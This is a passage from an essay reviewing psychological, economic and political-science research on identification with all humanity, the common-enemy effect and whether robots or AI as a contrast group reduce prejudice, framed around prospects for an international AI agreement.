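The psychologist Sam McFarland and two colleagues developed a questionnaire to find out who these people are. *All Humanity Is My Ingroup* (McFarland, Webb and Brown, 2012) presents it as a measure of caring for all humanity and not just for one's own ingroups. The full version has nine questions, which people answer about their community, their compatriots and all humans everywhere. The questions include how close they feel to each group, how much they care (feel upset, want to help) when bad things happen to its members, and how much they believe in being loyal to it.

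People with high scores for humanity tend to be more empathetic and less prejudiced. In the research that *Perceived parenting and identification with all humanity* summarises, scores correlate at about 0.5 with empathetic concern, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. They correlate at between −0.3 and −0.6 with ethnocentrism and authoritarianism, and at −0.36 with support for a wall on the Mexican border. Hamer and McFarland (2023), in *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity*, add a long list of other links, including donating blood, supporting international charities and forgiving former national enemies. (Another study, *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind*, links it to experience with AI.)

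Some of these links are close to circular. Someone who says she wants to help people all over the world will probably also say she supports international charities. According to *Further Examination of the Factor Structure and Validity*, the questions measure two things, one to do with helping, responsibility and loyalty, and the other with ordinary identification with a group. The helping questions strongly influence the scale's links with other measures. These links may come largely from caring about strangers, and less from feeling like a member of a group called humanity.

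Studies of people who made real sacrifices provide stronger evidence. Marsh (2023), in *Identification with All of Humanity (IWAH) Predicts Extraordinary Altruism*, gave the IWAH scale to 27 altruistic kidney donors and 56 similar people who had not donated. For every additional point on the scale, a person was 80% more likely to be a donor. Giving a kidney to a stranger is a large sacrifice with no obvious connection to an enemy. The sample is small, though, and donating may have made the donors feel closer to humanity.

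Kristen Monroe studied people who rescued Jews and others during the Second World War. Hamer and McFarland report that the idea of belonging to one human family came up repeatedly in her interviews, often in similar words. The rescuers had an enemy in the Nazis, but so did many of their neighbours who rescued nobody, so having that enemy can't explain why only some people became rescuers. Monroe could only interview the rescuers long after the events, and some of them may have described their actions in nobler terms than they would have at the time.

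### How many people put humanity first

The share of people who say they identify with humanity depends heavily on the question. Verasight's *Nine-in-ten Americans say they identify as a human being above all else* (2026) reports that 88% of 1,000 American adults agreed that they identify this way. *Beyond WEIRD societies* (Hamer, Penczek and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the World Values Survey in which most people saw themselves as world citizens in all of 58 countries except Egypt, Morocco and Russia.

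But neither question asks people to compare humanity with anything else, and agreeing requires no sacrifice. When people rate their attachment to several groups separately, humanity scores lower. Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer (2023), in *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels*, asked adults in Argentina, Iran, Italy, Russia, South Africa and the United States how attached they felt to their local community, their nation and the world. In all six countries, attachment to the world was the weakest on average. Attachment to the nation was usually the strongest, though Russians felt closest to their local community. Americans' attachment to humanity had also been the weakest on McFarland's scale. A minority may still put humanity first, but most people seem to have a real attachment to it that ranks below the others.

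A weak attachment to humanity does not have to compete with stronger attachments to smaller groups. Hamer and colleagues measured identification with humanity among 9,807 students in 45 countries. Scores were higher in countries where people are especially loyal to their families and organisations, and India, South Africa and Ghana scored highest. The researchers had predicted the opposite, because they expected such people to draw a sharper line between insiders and outsiders. If loyalty to a small group used up the loyalty available for larger ones, scores in those countries should have been lower. The differences between countries were fairly small, however, and students may not be typical of their countries.

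### Paying for a group that spans the world

Nancy Buchan and her colleagues tested whether people who say they identify with the world will also give money to benefit it. They recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries, balanced by age, gender and social status. The team included Brewer, whose optimal distinctiveness theory implies that humanity is too large a group to inspire much loyalty.

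In the most relevant part of the experiment, each participant had ten tokens to divide among three accounts. A token was worth what 50 US cents would buy in the United States.

| Account | Who shares the money | What happens to each token | What the giver gets back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | The participant | It keeps its value | 1 token |
| Local | Four people from the same area | Researchers double it | ½ token |
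| World | The same four and eight people in two other countries | Researchers triple it | ¼ token |

If all twelve people keep their tokens, each goes home with ten. If they all put everything in the local accounts, each gets 20, and if they all put everything in the world account, each gets 30. But each person always does best by keeping the tokens, since someone who moves a token from the personal account to the world account loses three-quarters of its value. This makes the game a version of the prisoner's dilemma with an extra temptation to help only one's neighbours.

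The researchers did not name the other countries, so participants could not favour an ally or punish a rival. The world group also had no other group to compete with.

In 2009, Buchan and colleagues reported that people in more globalised countries gave more to the world account. *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011), their second paper, found that people who identified more strongly with the world also gave more, and not just because they expected others to give more. After accounting for attachment to the locality and the nation, Grimalda and colleagues estimated that someone with the highest possible score for identification with the world would give 1.77 more of their ten tokens than someone with the lowest. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 2.5 tokens.

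Grimalda and colleagues also looked at how much people gave to local and national groups in other parts of the experiment. Those who identified with the world gave more to these groups too, so they were not neglecting their neighbours to help distant strangers. Attachment to the nation did not predict higher contributions at any level once the researchers accounted for the other attachments, and people with more of it gave less to their local group.

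This is some of the best evidence against premise 2, because people gave up real money for a group that spanned several countries and had no enemy. The main limit is that the sacrifice was small. Even if the extra 1.77 tokens all came out of the personal account, they cost the giver only about 1.3 tokens, or 66 cents. The researchers also did not experimentally change how much people identified with the world, so a generous temperament might explain both the identification and the giving. In Russia, people who identified with the world did not give detectably more to the world account.

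Such generosity may not last, however. People with a strong global identity overestimated what others would give to the world account, and their forecasts were less accurate than everyone else's. They made each decision without learning what the others had done. In a long-running agreement they would find out, and some of them might then stop giving.

*Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game* describes a later experiment in which 1,401 people did play repeatedly. When players could cooperate with a local group, they cooperated less with the global one, though a larger reward for global cooperation made up for this. Identity affected how much people cooperated, and cooperating also affected their identity, which supports De Dreu's argument that identification often comes from cooperation. The results also suggest that a worldwide agreement could start with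 good incentives, with fellow feeling developing later, much as Fry and colleagues think happened in Italy and the United States.

The relation between globalisation and identity is less clear than Buchan's first results suggest. Hamer and colleagues found that students in less globalised countries identified more with humanity, whereas Buchan's participants gave more money in more globalised countries. Both findings may be right, since one is about feelings and the other about money. Buchan's study also covered only six countries, so something else about them could explain the giving. Still, it isn't safe to assume that more trade and travel will make people feel more like members of one human group.

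### Shared ancestry and shared experience

Contact with different kinds of people early in life may lead people to identify with humanity without needing an enemy. Hamer and McFarland asked 313 American students and a representative sample of 1,000 Poles about their childhood and adolescence. Those who remembered growing up among different groups, having friends in them, and helping or receiving help from their members identified more with humanity as adults. This was still true after accounting for empathy, openness and authoritarian attitudes. But people who now feel close to all humanity may be more likely to remember such friendships.

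In the 2024 paper "Why Care for Humanity?", Lukas Reinhardt, Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues started from the premise that shared ancestry and shared life-changing experiences create strong bonds in families, tribes and nations. They asked whether the same things could bond humanity as a whole. The University of Oxford's *Study reveals how humanity could unite to address global challenges* describes their two studies, which had more than a thousand American participants in total.

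In the first, people watched a talk in which the journalist A. J. Jacobs explained that all humans have common ancestors and so belong to one large family. To measure their bond with humanity, the researchers asked them to choose the pair of circles, one for themselves and one for humanity, whose overlap best matched the relationship. People who had watched the talk chose more overlap than a control group who answered before watching it. They also felt closer to supporters of the opposing political party. Freud would have expected the opposite, that a group that included everyone would look for a target among its own members, and those supporters were the most obvious target for these Americans.

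In the second study, mothers felt closer to women elsewhere in the world who shared their experiences of motherhood. The researchers compared existing bonds and did not create new ones, and mothers have an obvious contrast group in people who are not mothers. Motherhood exists in every country, but it leaves out most men, so it can't by itself bind all of humanity.

In both studies, people with stronger bonds were also more generous when they divided hypothetical money between members of two groups. The university says that this measure predicts decisions about real money very well, but people in the first study may simply have known what answer would be polite after hearing that humanity is one family. A control group that watched an unrelated talk would have been more informative, and so would a second measurement a month later. Whitehouse said that the team had shown "we can create powerful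 bonds uniting all of humanity," but one talk and a measure that uses circles are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

### The first weeks of the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, people almost everywhere faced the same danger, and governments asked them to accept real costs to protect others. It was a natural test of whether identification with humanity makes a difference outside the laboratory. Frenzel, Junker and colleagues (2022), in *Perceptions of the Targets and Sources of COVID-19 Threat*, surveyed 1,454 people in Germany at the end of March 2020 and 989 of them again about four weeks later. They asked how great the threat of the virus was to various groups, and how threatened people felt by those groups, both on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first survey, the averages were:

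| Group | Threat to the group | Feeling threatened by the group |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent | 3.11 | not asked |
| Family and close friends | 3.29 | 2.12 |
| Neighbours | 3.20 | 2.31 |
| Own country | 3.80 | 3.07 |
| Humankind, or people from other countries | 4.06 | 2.89 |

People thought the virus was more dangerous to large and distant groups than to themselves and their families. They also felt more threatened by distant groups than by the people around them, although they found their fellow residents of Germany slightly more threatening than people from other countries. But people can feel threatened by a group without blaming it. Someone can keep away from strangers on a train without thinking those strangers caused the pandemic.

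Frenzel and colleagues expected identification with humankind to change both patterns. People who identified more with humankind were slightly more inclined to see the larger groups as more endangered. But there was no detectable difference in how much more threatening they found distant groups than their own families, and the second survey gave the same results. People could therefore feel that everyone was in danger together and still see the danger as coming from other people. This is a reason to doubt that a wider identity will stop people from turning on each other in a crisis. The survey did not compare people who had an enemy with people who did not, so it isn't evidence that an enemy would help.

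The survey's results on health guidelines are more encouraging. Frenzel and colleagues asked people how well they were following the guidelines, which included avoiding friends, keeping their distance and helping vulnerable people with their shopping. People who identified more with humankind reported following them more closely, with correlations of 0.33 in the first survey and 0.30 in the second. For comparison, the correlations between following the guidelines and seeing the virus as a threat to humankind were 0.31 and 0.40. These correlations are moderate, and the behaviour was more demanding than giving away a few tokens.

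Another result from the same survey may support the objection. People who found distant groups much more threatening than their own families followed the guidelines more closely, but people who mainly thought that distant groups were in more danger did not. Fear of other people seems to have motivated compliance more than concern for them did. But following most of the guidelines meant keeping away from others, which a frightened person would want to do anyway. Rules that required people to approach strangers and trust them, as an inspection agreement on AI would, might have produced the opposite result.

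An international study, *Identifying with all humanity predicts cooperative health behaviors and helpful responding*, found a similar link with health behaviour in a comparison of ten possible predictors. It also found that people who identified with humanity gave more helpful answers to moral dilemmas, though the dilemmas were imaginary. Both surveys relied on self-reports, which could exaggerate the link, because people who want to look like good citizens of the world will probably also claim to have stayed at home.

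## When a common threat or enemy unites people

A common enemy might make it easier for a group to hold together, even if the group can do so without one. People who hope that AI will frighten the world into cooperating are assuming this, and also that a danger works as well as an enemy. Economists call the general idea the common-enemy effect, and some have worked out when completely selfish players should show it.

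### A valley with two ends

*Cooperation and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2012) compares defence against a natural threat with defence against an enemy. The players' protection from a natural threat depends on the sum of their efforts, but their protection from an enemy depends on the smallest effort, because the enemy attacks wherever the defence is weakest.

Suppose two towns, Easton and Weston, lie at opposite ends of a valley. Once a year raiders enter by one end or the other, and unless a guard stops them, they take 4 from each town. A town can pay 3 to guard its own end. To begin with, suppose the raiders behave like the weather and choose an end by tossing a coin. One guard then stops them half the time, which saves each town 2 on average, and two guards always stop them. Compared with a year in which nobody guards, the towns gain or lose the following amounts (Easton's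 result comes first):

| Raiders toss a coin | Weston guards | Weston doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Easton guards | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Easton doesn't | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever Weston does, Easton's guard costs Easton 3 and saves it only 2, so neither town posts one, although both would be better off if both did.

Now suppose the raiders look before they choose. A single guard is useless against them, because they simply use the other end.

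| Raiders look first | Weston guards | Weston doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Easton guards | 1, 1 | −3, 0 |
| Easton doesn't | 0, −3 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt. Easton does better by guarding its end if Weston guards too (1 rather than 0), but worse if Weston doesn't (−3 rather than 0). If Easton thinks Weston will guard with probability *p*, the expected value of guarding is *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, which is positive when *p* is above three-quarters. The towns can end up better off with clever raiders than with careless ones, because cooperation is now stable if they can get it started.

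De Jaegher and Hoyer conclude from their model that a well-meaning government may prefer to let its people think a natural threat is an enemy, even though it knows otherwise. They also conclude that an enemy has a reason to attack at random, as nature does, because its victims then go back to leaving the work of defence to each other.

The result depends on some strong assumptions. De Jaegher and Hoyer (2016) show in *Collective action and the common enemy effect* that the attacker's intelligence matters only if the defenders move first and visibly, and if the attacker cannot commit to attacking at random. Even then, an intelligent attacker sometimes makes joint defence less likely. In the valley, for example, suppose a guard costs 1 instead of 3. Each town then gains a point by guarding against the coin-tossers whatever the other town does, so both guard. Against raiders who look first,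 a lone guard is a waste of money, so each town has to trust the other to guard too, and may decide not to.

The trust required also grows quickly with the number of parties. Suppose the valley has ten entrances and ten towns, with the original costs and benefits. Easton now needs more than a 75% chance that all nine other towns will guard. If the towns decide independently, Easton has to be about 97% confident in each of them.

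The game changes here because the outcome depends on the weakest point, and that can be true of a threat without an enemy. The sea, for example, comes in over the lowest stretch of a dike. Similarly, if the least careful laboratory in the world could build an AI system that endangered everyone, the care taken elsewhere would not make up for it. A limit on AI would then be more like the second table than the first, though with nearly two hundred governments instead of two towns.

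An enemy could also produce cooperation in other ways. *Common-Enemy Effects* (De Jaegher, 2021) counts nature as a possible enemy and sorts the game-theoretic research into four strands. In the first, as in the valley, the threat makes each player's effort more critical. The second consists of experiments on how people behave when groups interact. In the third, some players form a coalition against another player in a contest, and the fourth consists of attempts to formalise the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend. The last two require an outsider, so all of humanity could unite in those ways only against something that was not human. Humanity could unite in the first way whenever the danger has a weakest point.

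Hoyer and De Jaegher (2023), in *Network disruption and the common-enemy effect*, add a case in which players spend resources to maintain links with one another and an enemy tries to cut them. When links take a lot of resources to maintain, the enemy's presence can stabilise an efficient network that would otherwise break down. A similar effect may be why governments keep spare communication channels open to rivals, since a spare channel is much more valuable when someone might cut the main one.

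### Who said what

None of these players feels anything for the others. Psychologists have asked whether a threat also changes how people see each other, and *Unite against* (Flade, Klar and Imhoff, 2019) looked for such a change using a memory test. Participants saw statements alongside the faces or names of the several people who had made them. The statements were about either everyday life or a common threat such as terrorism or disease, and the speakers belonged to two obvious categories, such as Black and White Americans. Participants then tried to remember who had said what.

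This design relies on the mistakes participants make. Suppose there are four Black and four White speakers, and a participant can't remember which of them made a remark. Three of the seven wrong speakers share the actual speaker's race, so if she picks among the seven at random, she will get the race right about 43% of the time. If she gets it right much more often than that, she has remembered the speaker's race but not who the speaker was, which means she was sorting the speakers by race.

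Participants sorted the speakers by group less when the conversation was about a common threat. Flade and colleagues found this for race in two American studies with 183 and 144 participants, and for gender in a German study with 101. A fourth study, with 168 people in Israel, used Jewish and Arab speakers and separated the effect of a common threat from that of a common goal. In an article for SPSP, Flade adds that the speakers did not need to like each other or work together, and that the effect appeared even when the participants were not directly threatened.

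This suggests that a threat can quickly and easily weaken the boundary people see between groups, even groups in violent conflict. Since disease was one of the threats, the danger may not need to be an agent. But people can see a weaker boundary and still see two groups, and confusing a Jewish speaker with an Arab one involves no sacrifice for either of them.

### What survivors of wars do

Wars, the setting Sumner had in mind, provide better evidence of sacrifice. *Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed data from sixteen studies of wars in places such as Uganda, Burundi, Nepal and Georgia. Within each society, it compared people who had experienced more violence with people who had experienced less. The first group scored 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations higher on an index that combined measures such as joining local groups, voting and sharing money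 in experimental games. The difference was small but showed no sign of fading over time.

The difference was larger in the games alone. In them, people who had experienced more violence were more generous or cooperative towards their own group by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference in how they treated outsiders was 0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero. War therefore seems to make people more generous or cooperative mainly towards their own group, though only four of the estimates concerned outsiders.

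The group that a common threat unites can be as small as a village. Sierra Leone's civil war of 1991 to 2002 killed more than 50,000 civilians and drove nearly half the population from their homes. Ethnic and religious divisions were not central to it. Eight years after the violence, researchers asked villagers in the north-west to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Direct victims of the violence were less selfish than other villagers, by 23 percentage points, when the partner came from their own village, but there was no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant village. The people in the distant village were not the enemy, and many of them must have suffered in the same war, but this did not make them part of the victims' group.

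A study of young street footballers in the same country found that those from the worst-affected backgrounds gave more to their teammates but not to their opponents. They also received more yellow and red cards. In Tajikistan, where the civil war of the 1990s often set neighbours against each other, victims of violence were less trusting than other people of an anonymous person from their own village, especially where the opposing sides lived side by side.

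Bauer and colleagues' results don't fully support either side of the argument. The greater generosity within groups fits Sumner's view, but he also expected hatred of outsiders to grow, and victims were no less generous to outsiders than other people were. The studies also compare people who mostly had the same enemy, so they test the effect of suffering violence, not of having an enemy. Victims of ordinary crime show a similar, if anything slightly larger, increase in cooperation, which makes it doubtful that having an enemy is what matters. And since violence can't be randomly assigned, some of the difference may exist because attackers targeted a village's leading families, who were already active in the community.

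### Federations and the threats behind them

States sometimes make sacrifices for one another too, and the largest is to give up some of their powers permanently by joining a federation. In 1964, the American political scientist William Riker argued that states do this only if the politicians who propose the federation want to expand the territory they control, usually to meet an outside military or diplomatic threat or to prepare for aggression of their own (quoted in *Alliances Versus Federations*, 1994). This is premise 2 applied to states. If Riker was right, governments would give a common authority real powers over AI only if they feared or planned to attack somebody.

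His theory is hard to test, because nearly every country has some neighbour to worry about. To explain why Nigeria became a federation in 1954, he pointed to the ambitions of Ghana under Kwame Nkrumah. Ghana was then still a British colony, with far fewer people than Nigeria and no shared border. If that counts as a threat, it is difficult to think of a federation that formed without one.

Filippov (2005), in *Riker and Federalism*, reports that scholars tend to reject Riker's claim that a military threat is necessary, although he thinks they have been too quick to dismiss the rest of Riker's work. *Alliances Versus Federations* points out that states under threat sometimes federate and sometimes only form an alliance. A threat that is present in both cases can't explain the choice between them. Ziblatt (2011), in *Rethinking The Origins of Federalism*, compares the unification of Germany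 and Italy in the nineteenth century and concludes that federations come about through coercion as well as voluntary bargains. Prussia, for instance, defeated several of its future partners in a war in 1866.

The kind of threat may matter more than whether there is one. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2017) argues that China became centralised because it faced a severe threat of invasion from one direction, while Europe faced a wider variety of smaller outside threats and stayed divided. Governments fear such different things about AI that their situation looks more like Europe's than China's.

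If an enemy holds a federation together, the federation should weaken when the enemy goes away. Yugoslavia fits this prediction. The sociologist Duško Sekulić has argued that the end of the Soviet threat helped cause its collapse. But the Soviet Union itself broke up in 1991, when its main rival was as strong as ever. A defender of Riker could answer that Gorbachev had spent several years making that rival seem less threatening. Many people also attribute the growing divide between the two main parties in the United States to the end of the Cold War. In the same decades, however, conservative Southerners moved to the Republican Party, incomes became more unequal and Congress changed its rules in ways that encouraged party discipline. Because there was only one Cold War, comparing the periods before and after it can't separate these causes.

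### American parties and foreign enemies

The political scientist Rachel Myrick avoided this problem in 2021 by studying individual crises and running an experiment. She first collected what members of Congress had said since 1873 about the thirty countries that had ever caused a security crisis for the United States. A computer program then predicted each speaker's party from the words alone. Accuracy no better than chance meant the two parties were talking about the country in the same way, and higher accuracy meant they were more divided. Crises made little consistent difference. Before 1940, the parties did sound more alike during a crisis, though this finding rests on a handful of cases. In recent decades, they have sounded slightly less alike during one.

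Myrick also used 1,457 Gallup polls from 1953 to 2012 to measure the gap in presidential approval between the president's party and the other party. During a crisis, the gap narrowed by roughly 0.15 to 0.25 standard deviations. Half of this effect had disappeared by the next poll, usually a week or two later. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the parties were less divided for a while, but within two years they were more divided than ever before on both of Myrick's measures.

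In June 2019, she recruited 2,500 American adults for the experiment. A fifth read nothing about China. The others read that the risk of conflict with China was higher than at any time since the Cold War, with examples such as spying and the ability to attack electric grids. Some versions attributed the warning to nonpartisan experts, and others to the Trump administration. Everyone then rated both parties from 0 to 100. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party was about one to three points smaller among those who read the warning, but this difference was not statistically significant. That was true even when the text also described a coming "ideological battle" over democracy and human rights.

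The same facts could bring people's opinions about China together or drive them apart, depending on who presented them. The gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether China was a threat was about a third as large as in the control group when the experts gave the warning, and about twice as large when Trump gave it.

Eddy Yeung and Weifang Xu repeated the experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, and added a version in which the warning came from the Biden administration. By then, most people in both parties already saw China as a threat. The warnings increased support in both parties for measures such as more military spending and less trade with China, regardless of who gave them. Trump's name no longer had a clearly divisive effect. But the warnings didn't reduce people's dislike or distrust of the other party on any of four measures. A shared threat can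 apparently increase support for a policy among people who still dislike each other. That is encouraging if an AI treaty needs only agreement on a rule. It is less encouraging that the warnings also increased support for restricting scientific exchange with a foreign country.

These texts were rather dry, and a more frightening one might work better. *Us And Them* (Schwartz and Tierney, 2025) tested this with vivid descriptions of the danger from China. The descriptions reduced polarization only when participants also learned that policymakers from both parties agreed about the threat. But this unity also made participants more willing to break norms on the use of force against China. Sherif's complaint that a common enemy only moves the conflict to a larger scale seems to apply here.

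An enemy can also make relations between the parties worse. The experiment by Jahani and colleagues on Fourth of July reminders, run between October 2019 and January 2020, had a third version in which participants read that Russia, Iran and China were conspiring against American interests. Participants guessed the percentage of recent immigrants who had been to college, with extra pay for accuracy, and could revise their guess after seeing an answer supposedly from a member of the other party. That answer came from a bot and was about 50 points away from theirs. Republicans who had read about the enemies moved less towards the supposed Democrat's estimate than Republicans who had read about ancient drawings. Democrats showed no significant difference. In a survey afterwards, the Republicans who had read about the enemies also identified more strongly as Americans but no more with Democrats,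 so the reading had apparently strengthened a national identity that didn't include Democrats.

On 3 January 2020, during the experiment, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassim Suleimani, and many people feared a war. Republicans who took part after this date were less influenced by the supposed Democrat than those who took part earlier, whichever article they read. Jahani and colleagues treat this as further evidence that a common enemy can backfire. But President Trump's impeachment trial began in the Senate later that month, which could easily have had the same effect. Their main result is also about learning from opponents, not disliking them, and participants may have been sensible to ignore an estimate that was 50 points off.

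The best experimental evidence on the other side comes from a study of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. In *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?*, Kaiser and Seier (2023) had 1,403 Americans read one of three articles. One described the invasion as a threat to American interests, another described the parties' disagreement over President Biden's response to it, and the third explained how raindrops move on car windscreens. People who read about the threat rated their own party 48.5 degrees warmer than the other, compared with 51.4 degrees for those who read about raindrops.

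Participants then played a game in which two players earned money only if they chose the same action, and one of them could increase the total by accepting a smaller share. Reading about the threat raised the probability of cooperating by about 6.5 percentage points, from 40.3%. The increase was about the same whether the other player belonged to the participant's own party or the opposing one. So the threat made people more willing to compromise with members of both parties, but they still treated the two parties differently.

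Kaiser and Seier's result is close to Myrick's, although the two appear to conflict. Kaiser and Seier found a reduction of 2.9 degrees and called it modest, while Myrick found one of about one to three points and could not rule out chance. Both results are compatible with a common enemy uniting people slightly. In Levendusky's first experiment, a reminder of national pride that did not mention an enemy made people about 5 degrees warmer towards the other party. These experiments used different samples and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no support to the idea that an enemy has a unifying effect that nothing else can produce.

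All of these studies also share the weakness that reading about an enemy is very different from having one. A person who reads three paragraphs about China learns little that she didn't already know, and Sumner could fairly object that none of the participants was in a war.

### When a threat is likely to unite people

Common threats sometimes unite groups, but sometimes they do nothing or make things worse. Several conditions seem to make unity more likely.

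A common threat unites people only if joint action is useful and each party's share of it matters. In the valley, the same raiders produced cooperation or free-riding depending on how they chose their target. Joint effort also mattered at Robbers Cave, where the boys had to pull a truck together. If a government believes its actions won't affect whether AI turns out well or badly, the danger gives it no reason to cooperate, however frightened it is.

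The parties also need to face roughly the same danger. Many Americans thought that Russia's interference in the 2016 election had helped Trump, and Democrats came to see Russia as a much greater threat than Republicans did. Some dangers of AI are probably shared more evenly than others, because an uncontrollable system might harm everyone, while automation will harm some countries and workers much more than others.

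A common threat seems more likely to unite groups when people fear for their safety than when they fear for their share of something scarce. *Global Crisis Frame Matters for Unity*, by Miao, Liu and colleagues, reports three studies with 840 participants that used scenarios such as wars and air pollution. Cooperation between groups increased when the crisis appeared to threaten safety and decreased when it appeared to threaten resources. *Perceived Resource Scarcity Moderates the Effect of a Common Threat*, also by Miao, Liu and colleagues, reports another set of studies, in which pandemics and earthquakes promoted cooperation between groups when people did not think resources were scarce. This makes sense, because another group can help stop an epidemic but also competes for the last hospital beds. Two governments might therefore respond differently to a warning that AI could escape human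 control and a warning that there won't be enough advanced chips for both.

Agreement among leaders also matters, at least in divided countries. It was decisive in Schwartz and Tierney's experiments, and who delivered the message had a large effect in Myrick's. Division can also be a problem when the threat isn't a foreign army. Americans divided along party lines over COVID-19, both in how dangerous they thought it was and in what they did about it. Kaiser and Seier's evidence is more reassuring, since their article about the parties' disagreement had much the same effect as the one about the threat itself. They suggest that leaders can safely argue about how to respond to a threat as long as people agree that the threat exists. That condition was met in the spring of 2022, when large majorities in both parties supported strict sanctions on Russia. It may not be met for AI in countries where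 one party treats the danger as real and another calls it a hoax.

*Opposing and Promoting Effects* (2025) reports that the same kind of common threat can help or hurt cooperation, depending on how the groups already stood towards each other. Payoffs like those in the second table would produce this pattern even among selfish players. When observant raiders appear, a town will post a guard if it is 80% sure of its neighbour, but not if it is only 70% sure. The threat is then least useful to the groups that most need help, unless they can check what the others are doing.

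Finally, a threat may strengthen a different group from the one it endangers. Pandemics, pollution and economic crises endanger people everywhere, but *Common threats promote patriotism* (2026) found in three studies with 955 participants that they increase people's attachment to their own country. The victims in Sierra Leone similarly turned to their villages. People under threat seem to rely on whichever group already protects them, and no worldwide body protects people as their own governments do.

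That need not prevent the governments from working together. *United as one?*, by Bukowski, de Lemus and colleagues, reports four studies conducted during the pandemic with 2,772 participants. It distinguishes between people who respond to a threat by picturing a single group and people who picture a coalition of separate groups. Threats to a person's own identity and threats to their group's identity had different links with cooperation and with prejudice against minorities. A coalition could be enough for a government that wants inspectors in foreign laboratories, provided that its partners have as much to lose as it does.

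## AI as the group that humans are not

Floods, raiders and foreign armies bring people together by endangering them. AI might also bring people together by being unlike every human. A foreigner may seem familiar compared with a machine that never eats or sleeps. AI would then be a contrast group for humanity even if it threatened no one.

### Six studies with robots

Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020), in *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, tested this idea in six online studies with American participants. They started from the common ingroup identity model, in which people treat outsiders better once they count them as insiders. A reminder of robots, they thought, would make people notice the membership that all humans share. Latinos and Asians may eat different foods, they wrote, "but at least they eat." (The article gives the total number of participants as 3,312,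 but the samples it reports add up to 3,022.)

The first study surveyed 181 people. Those who were more anxious about robots were slightly less anxious about immigrants and about people of another race, religion or sexual orientation (a correlation of −0.18). But before fitting their models, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from each of that person's answers. This is a common way to correct for people who give high numbers to everything, but it also pushes correlations downwards. Suppose Fay rates her anxiety at 7 for robots and 5 for immigrants, while Gil rates his at 3 for both. Fay is more anxious than Gil about both groups. After the subtraction, she has +1 for robots and −1 for immigrants, and he has 0 for both, so she now looks less anxious than Gil about immigrants. With more questions, the distortion is smaller but goes in the same direction.

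In the second study, an experiment, participants read one of two news articles. "Robots: Here to Stay?" said that robots were taking more and more human jobs, and "Robots: Just a Fad?" said that robots would never take most human jobs. Among the 323 people who passed the attention checks, those who had read that robots were here to stay named fewer human groups that made them anxious. They also named fewer groups that they would not want as neighbours, an average of 0.38 out of four compared with 0.59. Both differences were small (*d* = 0.22) and only just statistically significant, with p-values of 0.044 and 0.048 against the usual threshold of 0.05. The difference on a third measure, resentment of immigrants, narrowly missed that threshold. Since nobody read a neutral article, the article about the fad may have made people more prejudiced, perhaps by leading them to think about humans who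 could take their jobs.

In the third study, 599 people rated how they would feel about an immigrant and people of a different race, religion or sexual orientation in five roles, including their child's spouse, their surgeon and their country's military commander. Participants who also rated "an advanced humanoid robot" for each role gave the human groups about 7.7 points more out of 100 than those who did not. This result was much clearer than the one from the news articles, but the contrast with a robot may explain it. A parent who has just considered a robot as a son-in-law will probably feel more relaxed about an immigrant. Participants also did not rate members of their own groups, so rating the robot may have raised their ratings of all humans without narrowing the gap between insiders and outsiders.

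### The bonus game

The fourth study did measure a gap. Jackson and colleagues asked 729 people to imagine that they were the treasurer of a futuristic community, with $3,000 to divide among thirty workers. They saw each worker's photograph and job, such as teacher or blacksmith, and chose a bonus of between $0 and $200. In one version, the thirty workers were ten White, ten Black and ten Asian people. In the other, the researchers added ten robots and showed each participant a random thirty of the forty workers. On average, workers from minorities received less than White workers by these amounts:

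| | Humans only | Humans and robots |
|---|---|---|
| Black workers | $4.67 | $1.29 |
| Asian workers | $2.58 | $1.18 |
| Black and Asian workers, White participants only | $4.37 | $1.50 |

An equal split would give everyone $100. Black workers received nearly 5% less than that without robots and a little over 1% less with them. The change was statistically significant for Black workers (p = 0.02) and for both minorities combined among White participants (p = 0.04), but not for Asian workers.

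The instructions described the robots as living and working beside the humans with roughly equal status. The robots took nobody's job. If the result is right, a contrast group can make people treat one another more equally without being a threat, though some participants may already have feared robots. Oddly, Castelo explained the findings to a journalist partly by citing "this common threat that all humans seem to be facing".

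The treasurers were handing out imaginary money that would never be theirs, so none of them sacrificed anything. Similarly, merging the groups in Dovidio's poster experiment led people to spread their help more evenly, but not to give more of it. Fairer treatment of foreigners would be valuable in an AI agreement, but premise 1 of the objection is about making sacrifices.

### Whether a wider "we" explains the effect

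Jackson and colleagues tested in their last two studies whether robots reduce prejudice by making people identify with humanity, which they call panhumanism. In one study, 583 people wrote a few sentences about the growing robot workforce, a time they had felt very anxious, or their breakfast. They then sorted twelve groups, such as Muslims, immigrants and right-wing extremists, into two boxes, one of which also contained "you".

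People who had written about robots put one more group in their own box, on average, than the others did. Each extra group was associated with 0.12 points less anxiety about outsiders on a seven-point scale. Multiplying the two gives a statistically significant indirect effect of 0.12 points, which is the part of the robot essay's effect on anxiety that occurs through panhumanism. But those who wrote about robots were no less prejudiced overall than those who wrote about breakfast, on any of the three measures. The researchers suspect that sorting the groups was so absorbing that it weakened the essay's effect.

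That may be so, but the multiplication has its own weakness, because the researchers randomly assigned the essays but not the degree of panhumanism. Tolerant people presumably put more groups in their own box and also feel less anxious about outsiders, which would produce the second number even if moving a group into the box changed nobody's feelings.

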